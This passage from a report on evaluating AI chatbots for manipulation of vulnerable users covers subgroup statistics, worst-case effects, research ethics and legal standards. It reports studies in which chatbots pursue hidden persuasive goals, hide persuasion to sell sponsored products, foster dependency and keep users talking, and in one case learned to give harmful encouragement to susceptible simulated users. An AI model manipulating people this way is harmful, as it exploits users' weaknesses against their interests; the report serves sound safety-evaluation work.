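Sorting people into yes-or-no categories adds another distortion. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a paper on Alzheimer's drugs, points out that a trivial effect can create new "responders" by pushing borderline patients past the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of flipped beliefs has the same weakness, because it counts a participant who moves from 49 to 51 but not one who moves from 10 to 49.

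Repeated tests would be better evidence. Each participant could have several conversations with the AI and several control sessions, in random order. If the same people kept changing their views more with the AI than in the control sessions, they would probably be more susceptible. Norbury and Seymour note that such designs are rare in medicine because they are slow and expensive, and that they work only if one treatment wears off before the next. Persuasion may not wear off, so researchers would need a new topic each time. Participants might also grow warier over the sessions.

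An easier check is to compare the spread of changes in the two conditions, since an AI that affects some people much more than others will usually increase it. But this check could easily miss a small group. In the example above, an effect of 40 points on 1% of people and none on the rest would raise the standard deviation only from 10 to about 10.8.

### How many people does a study need?

If researchers can define a group in advance, they can measure the average effect on it by recruiting enough members. Suppose that 10% of the group make a harmful choice in the control condition, and that the AI raises this to 15%. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, and a 5% significance level, which is a 5% chance of a false alarm if the AI has no effect. The number of people needed in each condition is approximately

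n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For 10% and 15%, this gives 683, and a slightly more exact formula gives 686. The two conditions together need 1,372 members of the group. If the group is 5% of the population and the researchers recruit people at random, they need about 27,000 recruits to find that many.

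| Rise to detect | Group members per condition | Recruits if the group is 5% of people | Recruits if the group is 1% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 14,750 | 590,000 | 2,950,000 |
| 10% to 15% | 686 | 27,000 | 137,000 |
| 10% to 20% | 199 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| 10% to 30% | 62 | 2,500 | 12,000 |
| 10% to 50% | 20 | 800 | 4,000 |

Studies need far fewer people to detect large effects. In the invented million-user example, the most susceptible users' risk rises by 40 percentage points, so they would be easy to study if anyone knew who they were. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found in its first experiment that conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 points among a cross-section of adults. Detecting a rise of that size from 10% would take about 130 people per condition. If the susceptible group were 5% of the population, a study with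 two conditions would have to recruit about 5,200 people to include enough of them.

The existing manipulation studies would include too few people from a group of that size to detect any but large effects on it. If the group made up 5% of Akbulut and colleagues' 10,101 participants, it would have about 505 members. Split across nine experiments with three conditions each, that is about 19 people per condition, which is only enough to reliably detect an outcome rising from 10% to about 50%. Combining the nine experiments would give 168 people per condition, enough to detect a rise from 10% to 21%, but the result would combine responses about police cameras, investment funds and food supplements.

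Showing that one group is more susceptible than another usually takes even more people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, with two groups of equal size, the difference between their effects has twice the margin of error of the average effect, because each group supplies only half the data. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people. The factor falls to 4 if the difference equals the average effect, and to 1 if the AI affects only one of the groups. If one group is only 5% of the sample, the factor of 16 becomes about 84. An evaluator can avoid needing this larger sample by testing only whether the effect on the group exceeds a limit, not whether it exceeds the effect on other people.

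Small studies can also mislead when they find an effect. With 19 people per condition, a true rise of 5 points would reach significance less than 10% of the time, and only when chance inflated the estimate to about 20 points or more. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* calculates that at 10% power, significant results overstate the true effect more than threefold on average. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports that real clinical trials had a median power of 13%, at which a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

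### Oversampling, reweighting and partial pooling

Researchers can ask all 27,000 recruits a short screening question and then oversample the group, which means inviting a larger share of its members than of other people to have a conversation. They might test 1,372 members and 1,372 others instead of all 27,000.

The group then makes up half the sample but only 5% of the population, so the researchers must reweight the results before they report an average for everyone. Suppose the AI raises the risk of a harmful decision by 20 percentage points in the group and by 4 points among other people. The unweighted average is 12 points, but the correct population average is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8 points, which would meet a limit of 5. Reweighting reduces precision somewhat, so the estimate from these 2,744 people is about as precise as one from 1,500 people recruited at random. Reweighting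 also can't account for people missing from the study. If nobody with dementia took part, for example, the researchers have no results from people with dementia to reweight.

Partial pooling helps when a study includes several groups and some are small. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest on the estimates based on the least data. Suppose the overall effect is 5 points and effects on different groups typically differ from this by about 5 points. If a small group shows an effect of 25 points with a standard error of 12, partial pooling reduces the estimate to about 8. For a large group with the same result and a standard error of 2, it would reduce the estimate only to about 22.

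Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate overall and counteracts the exaggeration in small studies. But if the small group really is unusually susceptible, partial pooling can hide this by treating much of the group's result as noise and producing an estimate that is too low. Evaluators should therefore also publish the unpooled estimate and its margin of error.

### Looking for effects in many groups

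A researcher who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive even if the AI affects nobody, assuming the tests are independent. Pre-registration, which means publishing the list of groups before collecting data, stops researchers from testing dozens of groups and reporting only the most striking results.

False alarms can still occur among the listed groups, so researchers also correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each test uses a level of 0.25%, and detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 1,300 people per condition instead of the 686 needed at 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings.

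*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* compared five AI models, with about 80 participants for each model in each condition. When the models tried to hide their persuasion, between 28.7% and 50.6% of participants chose a sponsored product, depending on the model. Yet none of the differences between models remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. A study comparing subgroups of 80 people would have the same difficulty detecting differences.

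Researchers can also let the data suggest the groups, as long as they don't use the same people to find a group and to measure the effect on it. *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (2025) describes the usual solution, sample splitting. For example, software might search data from half the participants and find that divorced men under 40 seem susceptible. The researchers would then test this finding on the other half. This gives a valid estimate but leaves fewer people for each step.

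These safeguards all reduce the risk of wrongly failing a safe model, but a harmful model could still pass, because a study with 19 people per condition will rarely find a significant effect. An evaluator could instead pass a model only if the whole margin of error for each group lies below the limit. If the true effect is zero, showing that it is below 5 points would take about 565 people per condition, again with a starting rate of 10%. Testing more groups would not require a correction, because a model that must pass in every group does not become more likely to pass by luck when groups are added.

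### The worst-case subpopulation effect

Instead of naming a group, researchers can choose a minimum size and ask how bad the average effect could be in any group at least that large. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this worst-case effect as

WTE(α) = the highest value of E[τ(X)] in any group that makes up at least a share α of people

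where τ(X) is again the average effect among people with the same recorded traits. A group can combine traits in any way, so the hardest-hit one simply contains the people with the highest values of τ. Researchers can therefore rank people by τ and average over the top share α. Investors do the same when they calculate the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

In the million-user example, the results are:

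| Minimum share, α | Who is in the hardest-hit group | Worst-case effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 1.67% |
| 10% | The 50,000 riskier users and 50,000 ordinary ones | 7.7% |
| 5% | The 50,000 riskier users | 14.4% |
| 1% | The 10,000 most susceptible users | 40% |

This turns the choice of reference population into one number. A developer that reports only the average has chosen an α of 100%, while one that promises to protect even the most susceptible 1% has chosen an α of 1%. With a 5% limit on extra risk, this model passes when α is above about 17% and fails when α is lower. Jeong and Namkoong recommend looking at this crossing point, which researchers can report without first agreeing on α.

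They developed the measure to check whether a study's findings would hold in a different population, so their examples look for the group with the weakest effect. The same calculation can find the group with the strongest effect. In American survey data from 2009, enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, was associated with more doctor visits on average. But the effect was no longer significant in the least affected 80% of people, and the average effect also lost significance as the population changed over the next decade. The result of a survey experiment on the word "welfare" was more robust. People were more likely to say that the government spends too much on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor", and the difference was significant even in the least affected 20%.

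### What the worst-case effect can miss

The figures for the million-user example depend on the recorded traits identifying the susceptible users perfectly. Suppose instead that the researchers recorded only age, and that susceptible users were equally common at every age. Every age group would then have an average extra risk of 1.67%, and so would the worst-case group, whatever the value of α. The model would pass a 5% limit at an α of 1% even though 10,000 people faced a risk of 40%.

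Kallus (2022) proves in *Treatment Effect Risk* that the average effect on the worst-affected individuals is always at least as bad as the average effect on the worst group that recorded traits can define. The harm measured in that group is therefore a minimum estimate of the harm to the worst-affected individuals. The gap could be large in the BeanStocks experiment, since none of the traits it recorded clearly predicted who accepted the offer. Asking participants about debts, bereavement or recent sleep might narrow the gap.

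The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences who talks to the AI and that every kind of participant has a chance of being in either condition. Random assignment ensures both. Participants must also not influence one another, and people with the same recorded traits must respond the same way, on average, inside and outside the study. The last assumption is doubtful if, for example, 80-year-old men who take surveys for money are sharper than other 80-year-old men with the same questionnaire answers.

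A small α also requires a large sample. Under Jeong and Namkoong's rule, detecting a worst-case effect of size ε with 80% power takes a sample size n of at least 6.2 × σ² ÷ ε², where σ² measures the noise in the estimate and grows as α shrinks. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the hardest-hit 5% of people would therefore take at least 21,600 participants. This is lower than the earlier 27,000 because the rule is for a test that looks for an effect in one direction only. The smallest α in Jeong and Namkoong's examples is 20%, and they expect the estimates to become unstable when α is very small.

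A high worst-case effect among crowd-workers is a bad sign for a model that millions of other people will use, even if the sample leaves out vulnerable people. If the effect is low, though, that is little evidence of how the model would affect people outside the sample.

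## What can replace tests on people who are too vulnerable to recruit?

No substitute can fully replace these tests, because none shows how far a chatbot would sway a vulnerable person. Simulated users can show how a model treats someone who seems vulnerable, and raters who know a user's circumstances can judge how much advice might hurt that user. Language models that predict people's belief changes are not yet accurate enough to help much. But many vulnerable adults could safely take part in low-risk experiments, so evaluators need substitutes for only some of the people current studies exclude.

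### What the rules on human research allow

The Belmont Report (1979), by a US national commission, sets out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who are less able to decide. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly. The commission warned researchers not to pick people because they are easy to find or manipulate, unless the research problem gives a reason to pick them.

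Manipulation research strains these principles because telling participants about a chatbot's hidden goal would change how they respond. The commission accepted incomplete disclosure only if the study needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing. Minimal risk is roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine check-up. A chatbot that secretly promotes an imaginary fund probably poses minimal risk to most adults. The risk might be greater for a man who has gambled away his house, and warning him would defeat the purpose of the test.

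Consent is also difficult. The Common Rule builds on the Belmont principles and covers research that federal agencies support (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026). It requires additional safeguards for people who are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The University of Illinois' *Vulnerable Populations* lists children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making and people at an economic or educational disadvantage as examples. According to PRIM&R, a research ethics organisation, a revision of the rule narrowed its concept of vulnerability to mean only vulnerability to coercion or undue influence.

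The rule's list therefore concerns whether people can freely agree to join a study, and it doesn't mention bereaved adults. But someone who gives in easily to a chatbot may also give in easily to a recruiter, so the trait that manipulation researchers are looking for can undermine consent. Payment can also undermine it. The Belmont commission noted that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue influence if a person is especially vulnerable, and a £50 fee could have that effect on someone who can't pay the rent.

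Children have more detailed protection under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), which covers research that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. Later amendments were not substantive, according to HHS's *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, and D* (2024).

| Risk to the child | Direct benefit to the child | Main conditions |
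|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Not required | The child agrees, if able to, and at least one parent gives permission |
| More than minimal | Expected | As above, and the benefit justifies the risk |
| Slightly more than minimal | None | The child agrees, usually both parents give permission, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition |
| Any other study | Not required | The study addresses a serious problem affecting children, and the head of HHS approves it after consulting experts and the public |

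A test of whether a chatbot can flatter 13-year-olds into staying online offers them no direct benefit. A review board could approve it if the risk was minimal. If the risk was higher, the third row would be a poor fit, because it covers research on a disorder or condition and being 13 isn't really either. The study would then probably need approval from the head of HHS.

These federal rules generally don't cover studies that companies pay for themselves, but companies may choose similar oversight. For example, an internal Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work of Akbulut and colleagues.

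### Does exclusion protect anyone?

Vulnerable people who are excluded from experiments can still use chatbots. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If a new model manipulates people in that state, its release will expose them to it without a consent form or debriefing. The Belmont commission recognised this problem in medicine, writing that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful". It also recorded a dispute about studies that pose more than minimal risk to children without directly benefiting them. Some people thought such research was inadmissible, while others objected that a ban would rule out work that could greatly benefit children in future.

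This is a strong argument against routinely excluding people, but it doesn't justify every experiment. The commission wanted less burdened groups to accept the risks of research first, unless a study directly concerns the more burdened group's condition. A study of how chatbots influence bereaved people fits that exception. Most adults who are bereaved, in debt or over 75 can also give informed consent. But an experiment with hidden manipulation on someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is very unlikely to meet the commission's requirements.

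### Making experiments less risky

The usual precaution is to keep the stakes small. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments, British participants believed they could lose at most 50p of a £1 stake. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that gave everyday advice with a hidden goal, and they avoided subjects such as self-harm. They warn that their data may underestimate manipulation in more serious settings. Small stakes could also lead to overestimates, since people may make less effort to resist when they can lose only 50p.

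Both studies ended with a debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. Shen and colleagues revealed the chatbot's hidden goal and gave participants contact details for the research team and the ethics board. But both studies took their final belief ratings before the debriefing, so those ratings can't show whether it undid the chatbot's influence. This matters more for some groups, such as people with poor memory, who might remember the advice and forget the correction.

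With a stopping rule, researchers decide in advance when they will end a conversation or the whole study. They might end a conversation if the participant mentions suicidal thoughts, or end the study if early results show a large effect. About 20 people per condition are usually enough to detect a rise in harmful choices from 10% to 50%, so researchers who checked the results after the first 20 in each condition might not need to expose hundreds more. They would need a stricter significance level, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Studies that stop early also tend to exaggerate the effect.

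Researchers can also study temporary states in healthy adults, as Bogliacino and colleagues did by rushing people. Researchers can't ethically make someone bereaved or homeless, but they could invite the same volunteers to chat at randomly chosen times, including late at night if the volunteers are already awake. That would compare each person when tired and when rested, without putting anyone into a worse state.

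Evaluators could also give the chatbot a helpful hidden goal, as Shen and colleagues did for some participants. For example, they could recruit people in debt and measure how easily the chatbot persuades them to call a free advice line. This would still deceive participants, but persuading them would be more likely to help than to harm them. The result would show how open these people are to influence in general, though they might still resist a loan advertisement that used the same techniques.

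### How realistic are simulated users?

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with stated traits in a test conversation. It can't be harmed in the way a participant can, and an evaluator can run thousands of conversations quickly. But where researchers have compared simulated users with people, the two behave quite differently.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks that an AI agent was supposed to complete for them. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents seem more successful than they were with people. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Given one message of each kind, a classifier could tell which was simulated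 about 88% of the time. Rewriting the prompt did not solve the problem, but changing the simulator's weights did. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes similar work in which researchers trained simulators on real conversations. Assistants performed substantially worse with these more realistic users.

These comparisons did not involve persuasion, and *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) points out that the requirements for a simulator depend on its purpose. An overly cooperative simulator might give in to manipulation too easily. But a simulator is a language model trained on descriptions of common scams, so it might resist where a person would not. Nobody can tell which error is larger without a comparison that involves persuasion.

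Another problem is that if a simulated user is prompted to be easily persuaded and then gives in, the evaluator learns only that it followed its instructions. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, gave each simulated participant in their study high or low expertise and high or low resistance. They told the least expert and least resistant type in its prompt that it usually lacked the information to resist suggestions and tended to accept advice.

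Akbulut and colleagues avoided this mistake by using simulated conversations only to measure propensity. Even so, the model used manipulative techniques more than twice as often with simulated participants as with people, though more aggressive prompts may account for part of the gap. When the model's only goal was to help the simulated participant decide, it used these techniques in 1.9% of its replies.

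Validating a simulated vulnerable user is harder still. To check a simulated widower, researchers would need to know how real widowers respond to manipulation, which is what they were trying to avoid testing. They could compare the simulator's responses to a harmless pitch with those of real widowers, but a close match there would not guarantee one for a harmful pitch.

### Raters who know the user's circumstances

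A rater can consider a vulnerable person's circumstances without involving that person. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise to a user who wants to get in shape for a big event. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

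This is the study described in the first section, in which safety scores for highly vulnerable users fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 once the rater, OpenAI's o3 model, was given their circumstances. The scores were based on how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

Real users might avoid the problem by telling the chatbot about themselves. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic which facts they would be most likely to mention. They also asked ten professionals per topic which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two groups' top five had about four facts in common. When the researchers added five facts to the question, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but was still about a point below the score from a rater who knew nothing about the user. Users therefore seem to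 know what is relevant, but mentioning it isn't enough to make the answers equally safe for them. (They may also mention less in practice than they said they would.)

This method is best at finding advice that would hurt a particular person who followed it. It can't establish whether the person would follow the advice, because the rater has only a profile of 14 facts about them. An evaluator could measure influence in volunteers who can safely take part, and use raters to estimate how much the same bad decision would harm someone more vulnerable. The evaluator would first need to check the ratings against the judgement of human experts.

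### Can a model predict whose beliefs will change?

If a language model could read a conversation and predict how far it would change someone's mind, evaluators could estimate manipulation without recruiting anyone. Shen and colleagues built a benchmark called Puppet to test whether models can do this. They recruited 1,035 adults in the US and the UK through Prolific. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. The investing statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. Participants then talked with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. The groups differed in whether the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, a helpful one or none, and in whether it had the participant's profile.

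Four models then predicted each participant's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual changes in rating, where 1 would be perfect. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Model | Correlation | Correlation with the user's profile | Typical error without the profile |
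|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 21.9 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 21.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 21.3 points |

The correlations show that the models' predictions were somewhat informative, but their errors were large. Someone who read no conversations and predicted the average change for everyone would have had a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of participants' actual changes. The best model's error was only about a tenth smaller. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

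Adding the user's demographics and personality scores clearly improved predictions for only one of the four models. Either the models could not use this information or it does little to predict who will change their mind, as the weak results for personal traits in earlier experiments suggest. In both cases, adding "recently bereaved" to a profile would be an unreliable way to predict a bereaved person's response. Some people would also have changed their minds without the chatbot, so a predicted change does not measure the chatbot's effect.

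Automated manipulation detectors did even worse at predicting belief change. Shen and colleagues tried nine measures from earlier research, and only an overall rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of the change, with a correlation of just 0.14. The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language.

### Whom does the model think it is talking to?

Experts can also write tests for the behaviour they worry about. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a collection of 809 behaviours, some beneficial and some harmful. Clinicians, teachers and others can propose more without technical expertise. For each behaviour, a simulated user acts out three situations, once as a teenager and once as an adult, and puts pressure on the model at planned moments. Another model judges whether the behaviour occurred.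 Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

The tested models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they almost always encouraged the user to keep talking. They were also 20 percentage points less likely to give emotional support without signs of building dependency to teenagers than to adults. ImpactBench can therefore detect a difference in how models treat teenagers and adults without exposing any teenager to the worse treatment.

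Experts rated 81.4% of a sample of the conversations as realistic, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with real teenagers would be. A panel of outside experts mostly agreed with the automated judge but often disagreed with one another about the same behaviour. MIT Media Lab warns that the scores come from stress tests and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or directly measure its effect on users.

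ImpactBench measures propensity, so a model can fail without anyone being manipulated. But the evaluator still has to choose the simulated users. Suppose a model uses guilt in 1% of its replies to most people and in 40% of its replies to people who mention a bereavement. A test with a generic user would give a rate of 1%. A test with ten equally common profiles, one of them bereaved, would give an average of 4.9%. The evaluator would find the problem only by including a bereaved user and reporting the results for each profile separately.

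### Learning from real conversations

Records of real conversations also cover vulnerable users whom no evaluator would think to simulate. To protect users' privacy, a developer can have a language model label each conversation and show researchers only the totals, leaving out any category with very few people. But leaving out those categories may hide a small group of users who are badly affected.

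Researchers outside the company have fewer options. Kempermann and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their conversations, though the donors may not be typical users. They also note that if the EU designated a chatbot as a very large search engine, the Digital Services Act would give approved researchers access to data on individual interactions with it.

Conversation records lack a control group, but a developer could create one without making its chatbot more manipulative for anyone. If the developer suspects that the chatbot makes people feel guilty about leaving, it could invite users to join a trial and give a random half of the participants a version without this behaviour. If bereaved users with the original version stayed longer and later regretted it more often, the difference would be evidence of the behaviour's effect on bereaved people. Such a trial would come close to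 the measurement that the other substitutes can't provide, but it would cover only users who agree to take part and only behaviour that the developer already suspects.

Such a trial would also need a stopping rule. The Belmont commission cited the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld an effective treatment for syphilis from poor black men to avoid interrupting their project. A developer that found good evidence of harm would have to end the trial and give everyone the safer version.

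## What speaks for and against each standard?

Tests on average users give results that are easy to compare and that track total harm, but they can hide severe harm to a few people. Tests on vulnerable groups reveal some of that harm, though they may stigmatise those groups and miss harm to people outside them. A standard based on the most susceptible individuals suits systems that adapt to each user, but it could rule out honest and useful behaviour unless it applies only to manipulative conduct. Some scholars and campaigners reject dividing users in this way because they think everyone online is vulnerable at times.

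### Average users

If every harmful decision is equally bad, total harm is the average extra risk multiplied by the number of users, so lowering the average lowers the total. Averages also make it easier to compare two companies' models, provided both companies recruit similar cross-sections of people. If one tests pensioners and the other tests gamblers, the results don't show which model is safer. Developers can also predict an ordinary user's reaction to a message more easily than that of the most suggestible user in a million.

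There is also a moral case for the average-consumer standard. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) criticises the standard but connects it with an ideal of consumers as active people whose informed choices keep markets fair. On this view, a law that assumes people can't judge an offer for themselves treats competent adults like children.

Cohen (2019), in *Bringing Down the Average*, objects that judges imagine a consumer far more rational than real people. This mistake most harms women, minorities, and people who are poor, indebted or elderly, especially in consumer finance. Cohen would keep the standard but have judges assume a consumer less sophisticated than themselves. Judges would also consider the financial knowledge, likely biases and circumstances of the people concerned.

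An AI evaluator avoids part of this problem by measuring real people, so the results already reflect their biases and poor arithmetic. But an average doesn't show how harm is distributed. Suppose one model adds a 1% risk of a harmful decision for every user each month, while another adds a 50% risk for the same 2% of users and none for the rest. The average added risk is 1% a month for both models. After a year, users of the first model have made an average of 0.12 extra harmful decisions each, while the affected users of the second have made an average of six.

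Defenders of the average can reply that evaluators should weight each decision by the damage it does. This accounts for the pensioner who loses more than a salaried worker would. But anyone who thinks six harms to one person are worse than one harm each to six people still needs a separate limit for the worst-off users.

### Vulnerable groups

A group that makes up 1% of users barely affects the average, so a model can treat it badly and still have a low average rate of manipulation. The main fairness argument for testing the group separately is that good results for the majority then can't offset bad results for the group. The other argument is that the harm is foreseeable. A bank knows that some of its customers are in debt, and the maker of a companion app knows that lonely people will use it, so neither can treat harm to these people as a surprise.

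Helberger and colleagues describe critics who find group labels stigmatising, patronising and out of touch with how people live. Some consumer lawyers worry that the labels make legal protection look like something only weak people need. The labels are also imprecise. In the BeanStocks experiment, labelling 60-year-olds as the susceptible group would have misclassified two thirds of them.

The stigma depends largely on what people do with a label. A developer can publish the finding that its model doubles the risk for people over 75 without treating any of them differently. Older people would have reason to object if the developer then locked them out of its investment features instead of fixing the model. Imprecision also matters less for groups such as people in debt, whom evaluators would test because they have more to lose.

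It is harder to answer the complaint that any list of groups leaves people out. Adding circumstances such as bereavement helps, but each addition means another group to recruit.

Of the groups that lobby on EU consumer law, the technology industry comes closest to defending fixed categories. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (CCIA, 2026) describes a discussion that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association, held in Brussels in September 2026. Participants compared clear-cut categories with a more dynamic approach based on people's circumstances. Many thought the dynamic approach would fit poorly with EU privacy law, and participants called for targeted and proportionate rules. Some companies doubt that new rules are necessary. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European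 Commission that existing law already covers these harms.

### The most susceptible individuals

Some harms, such as suicide, are so severe that a risk to one user in 100,000 matters, and small benefits to everyone else do not make up for it. The other argument for this standard is that chatbots adapt to their users. A printed advertisement that misleads only a few unusual readers can't seek out more of them, but a chatbot can learn which users like harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues trained one that did this with 2% of its simulated users. An evaluator who dismissed those users as unrepresentative would have missed the model's main fault.

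The traditional objection to a standard based on the most easily misled people is that almost any honest message misleads someone, such as the few people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A second objection is that limits set for a few people restrict everyone. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to sell the general public any book that might corrupt young people, because the law limited adults to books suitable for children.

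CCIA sees a similar danger in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would ban repeatedly prompting users to reconsider a choice. A CCIA official quoted in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) warns that the ban could cover reminders to check a security warning or turn on multi-factor authentication.

Both objections are much weaker if the evaluator looks for a manipulative technique as well as an effect. When a user misreads a plain, accurate answer, the chatbot has not bypassed the user's reasoning. Under this test, a message with an invented deadline would count as manipulative, but a security reminder would not. The comparison with books is also imperfect, because every buyer of a book gets the same text, whereas a chatbot can stop pressing a distressed user to buy a product and still discuss it with everyone else.

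Evaluators would still have to decide how small a group they promise to protect, which is the share α in the worst-case calculation. They would also face conflicts between users. Suppose an assistant's investment reminders, which use false urgency, earn 990,000 people $50 each but lead 1,000 others to lose $20,000 each. An evaluator who cared only about totals would keep the reminders, because the gains of $49.5 million exceed the losses of $20 million. An evaluator with a strict limit on severe losses would remove them. The developer might avoid the conflict by dropping the false urgency, but it has a reason to try only if someone has noticed the losses to the smaller group.

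### Is everyone vulnerable online?

Helberger and colleagues argue that online businesses have undermined the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers. A business can test, adjust and personalise what each customer sees to look for the conditions under which that customer gives in. It may build a "persuasion profile", an estimate of which kinds of influence work best on one person. One customer might respond to hearing what friends have done, and another to a prominent button. Helberger and colleagues think a business makes its customers vulnerable by holding such profiles, even if it never uses them.

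They don't claim that everyone is vulnerable all the time, or equally so. They distinguish dispositional vulnerability, the potential to be vulnerable, from occurrent vulnerability, which has materialised. Everyone has the first kind online, but an experienced user may run a much lower risk than a naive one.

Campaigners have turned this idea into proposals for EU law. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) asks lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. Businesses would have to make their interfaces fair by design, and might have to test how people respond to them. A brief that Helberger co-wrote for the DSA Observatory (2026) recommends stating in the law that exploiting digital vulnerability is a breach of professional diligence.

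European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, takes a similar view but keeps the older categories. *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), written for EDRi, argues that tiredness and time pressure affect most people, but that manipulation still affects some groups more. It calls for companies to assess how their designs influence behaviour, keep records of their experiments and give regulators access to them.

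Critics of the theory reply that a concept this broad hides the needs of particular groups. *The Myth of the "Normal User"*, an essay on chatbot safety, estimates that on any given day about 70% of users belong to at least one vulnerable group, though it describes its figures as guesses. If that estimate were right, the result for "vulnerable users" would mostly reflect the majority of users and could hide the result for the 5–10% whom the essay puts in acute crisis. OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) proposes both measures for specific groups and measures for all consumers.

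The theory's most useful implication for evaluators is that they need to sample moments as well as people. Suppose everyone is exhausted or upset in 5% of their conversations, and a chatbot raises the risk of a bad decision by 20 percentage points in those conversations and by 1 point in the rest. The average is 1.95 points for every user, so comparing groups of people would miss the 20-point effect that comparing moments would find. Whether bad moments make people that much easier to manipulate is an open question, and the experiment that rushed participants found no sign of it.

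### Do legal standards transfer to evaluations?

A court usually decides whether to hold a company responsible for something it has already done, while an evaluator estimates how a model will affect people who have not used it yet. This difference is not absolute, since American and European law both prohibit practices that are merely likely to mislead, but it affects which parts of the law an evaluator should borrow.

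Foreseeability works poorly as a standard for evaluations. In law, it protects companies from blame for effects they had no reason to expect. One purpose of an evaluation is to find such effects, so a developer that tested only the groups it already expected to harm would defeat that purpose. Developers can use foreseeability to choose the minimum list of groups to test, but they shouldn't limit testing to those groups.

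Courts tolerate a small number of people being misled because the alternative is to punish a seller or ban speech. This reasoning applies only partly to AI evaluations. If a model fails, the developer can often retrain it and test again, and this milder consequence justifies a stricter limit. The case for a stricter limit is weaker if failure would permanently keep a useful product off the market.

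The burden of proof transfers well to evaluations because it corresponds to a statistical choice. BEUC wants businesses to prove they complied with the law once a consumer presents signs of an unfair practice, and EDRi wants them to justify their designs whether or not there are such signs. An evaluation would do the same by failing a model when the data can't rule out a harmful effect on a group, instead of passing it because the data don't prove one.

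### Treating everyone alike or detecting who needs help

A developer can protect susceptible users by removing a harmful behaviour for everyone or by trying to identify who needs protection. EDRi prefers the first approach. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat warn that a narrow focus on children encourages intrusive age checks, which shut young people out and leave the harmful design in place for everyone else.

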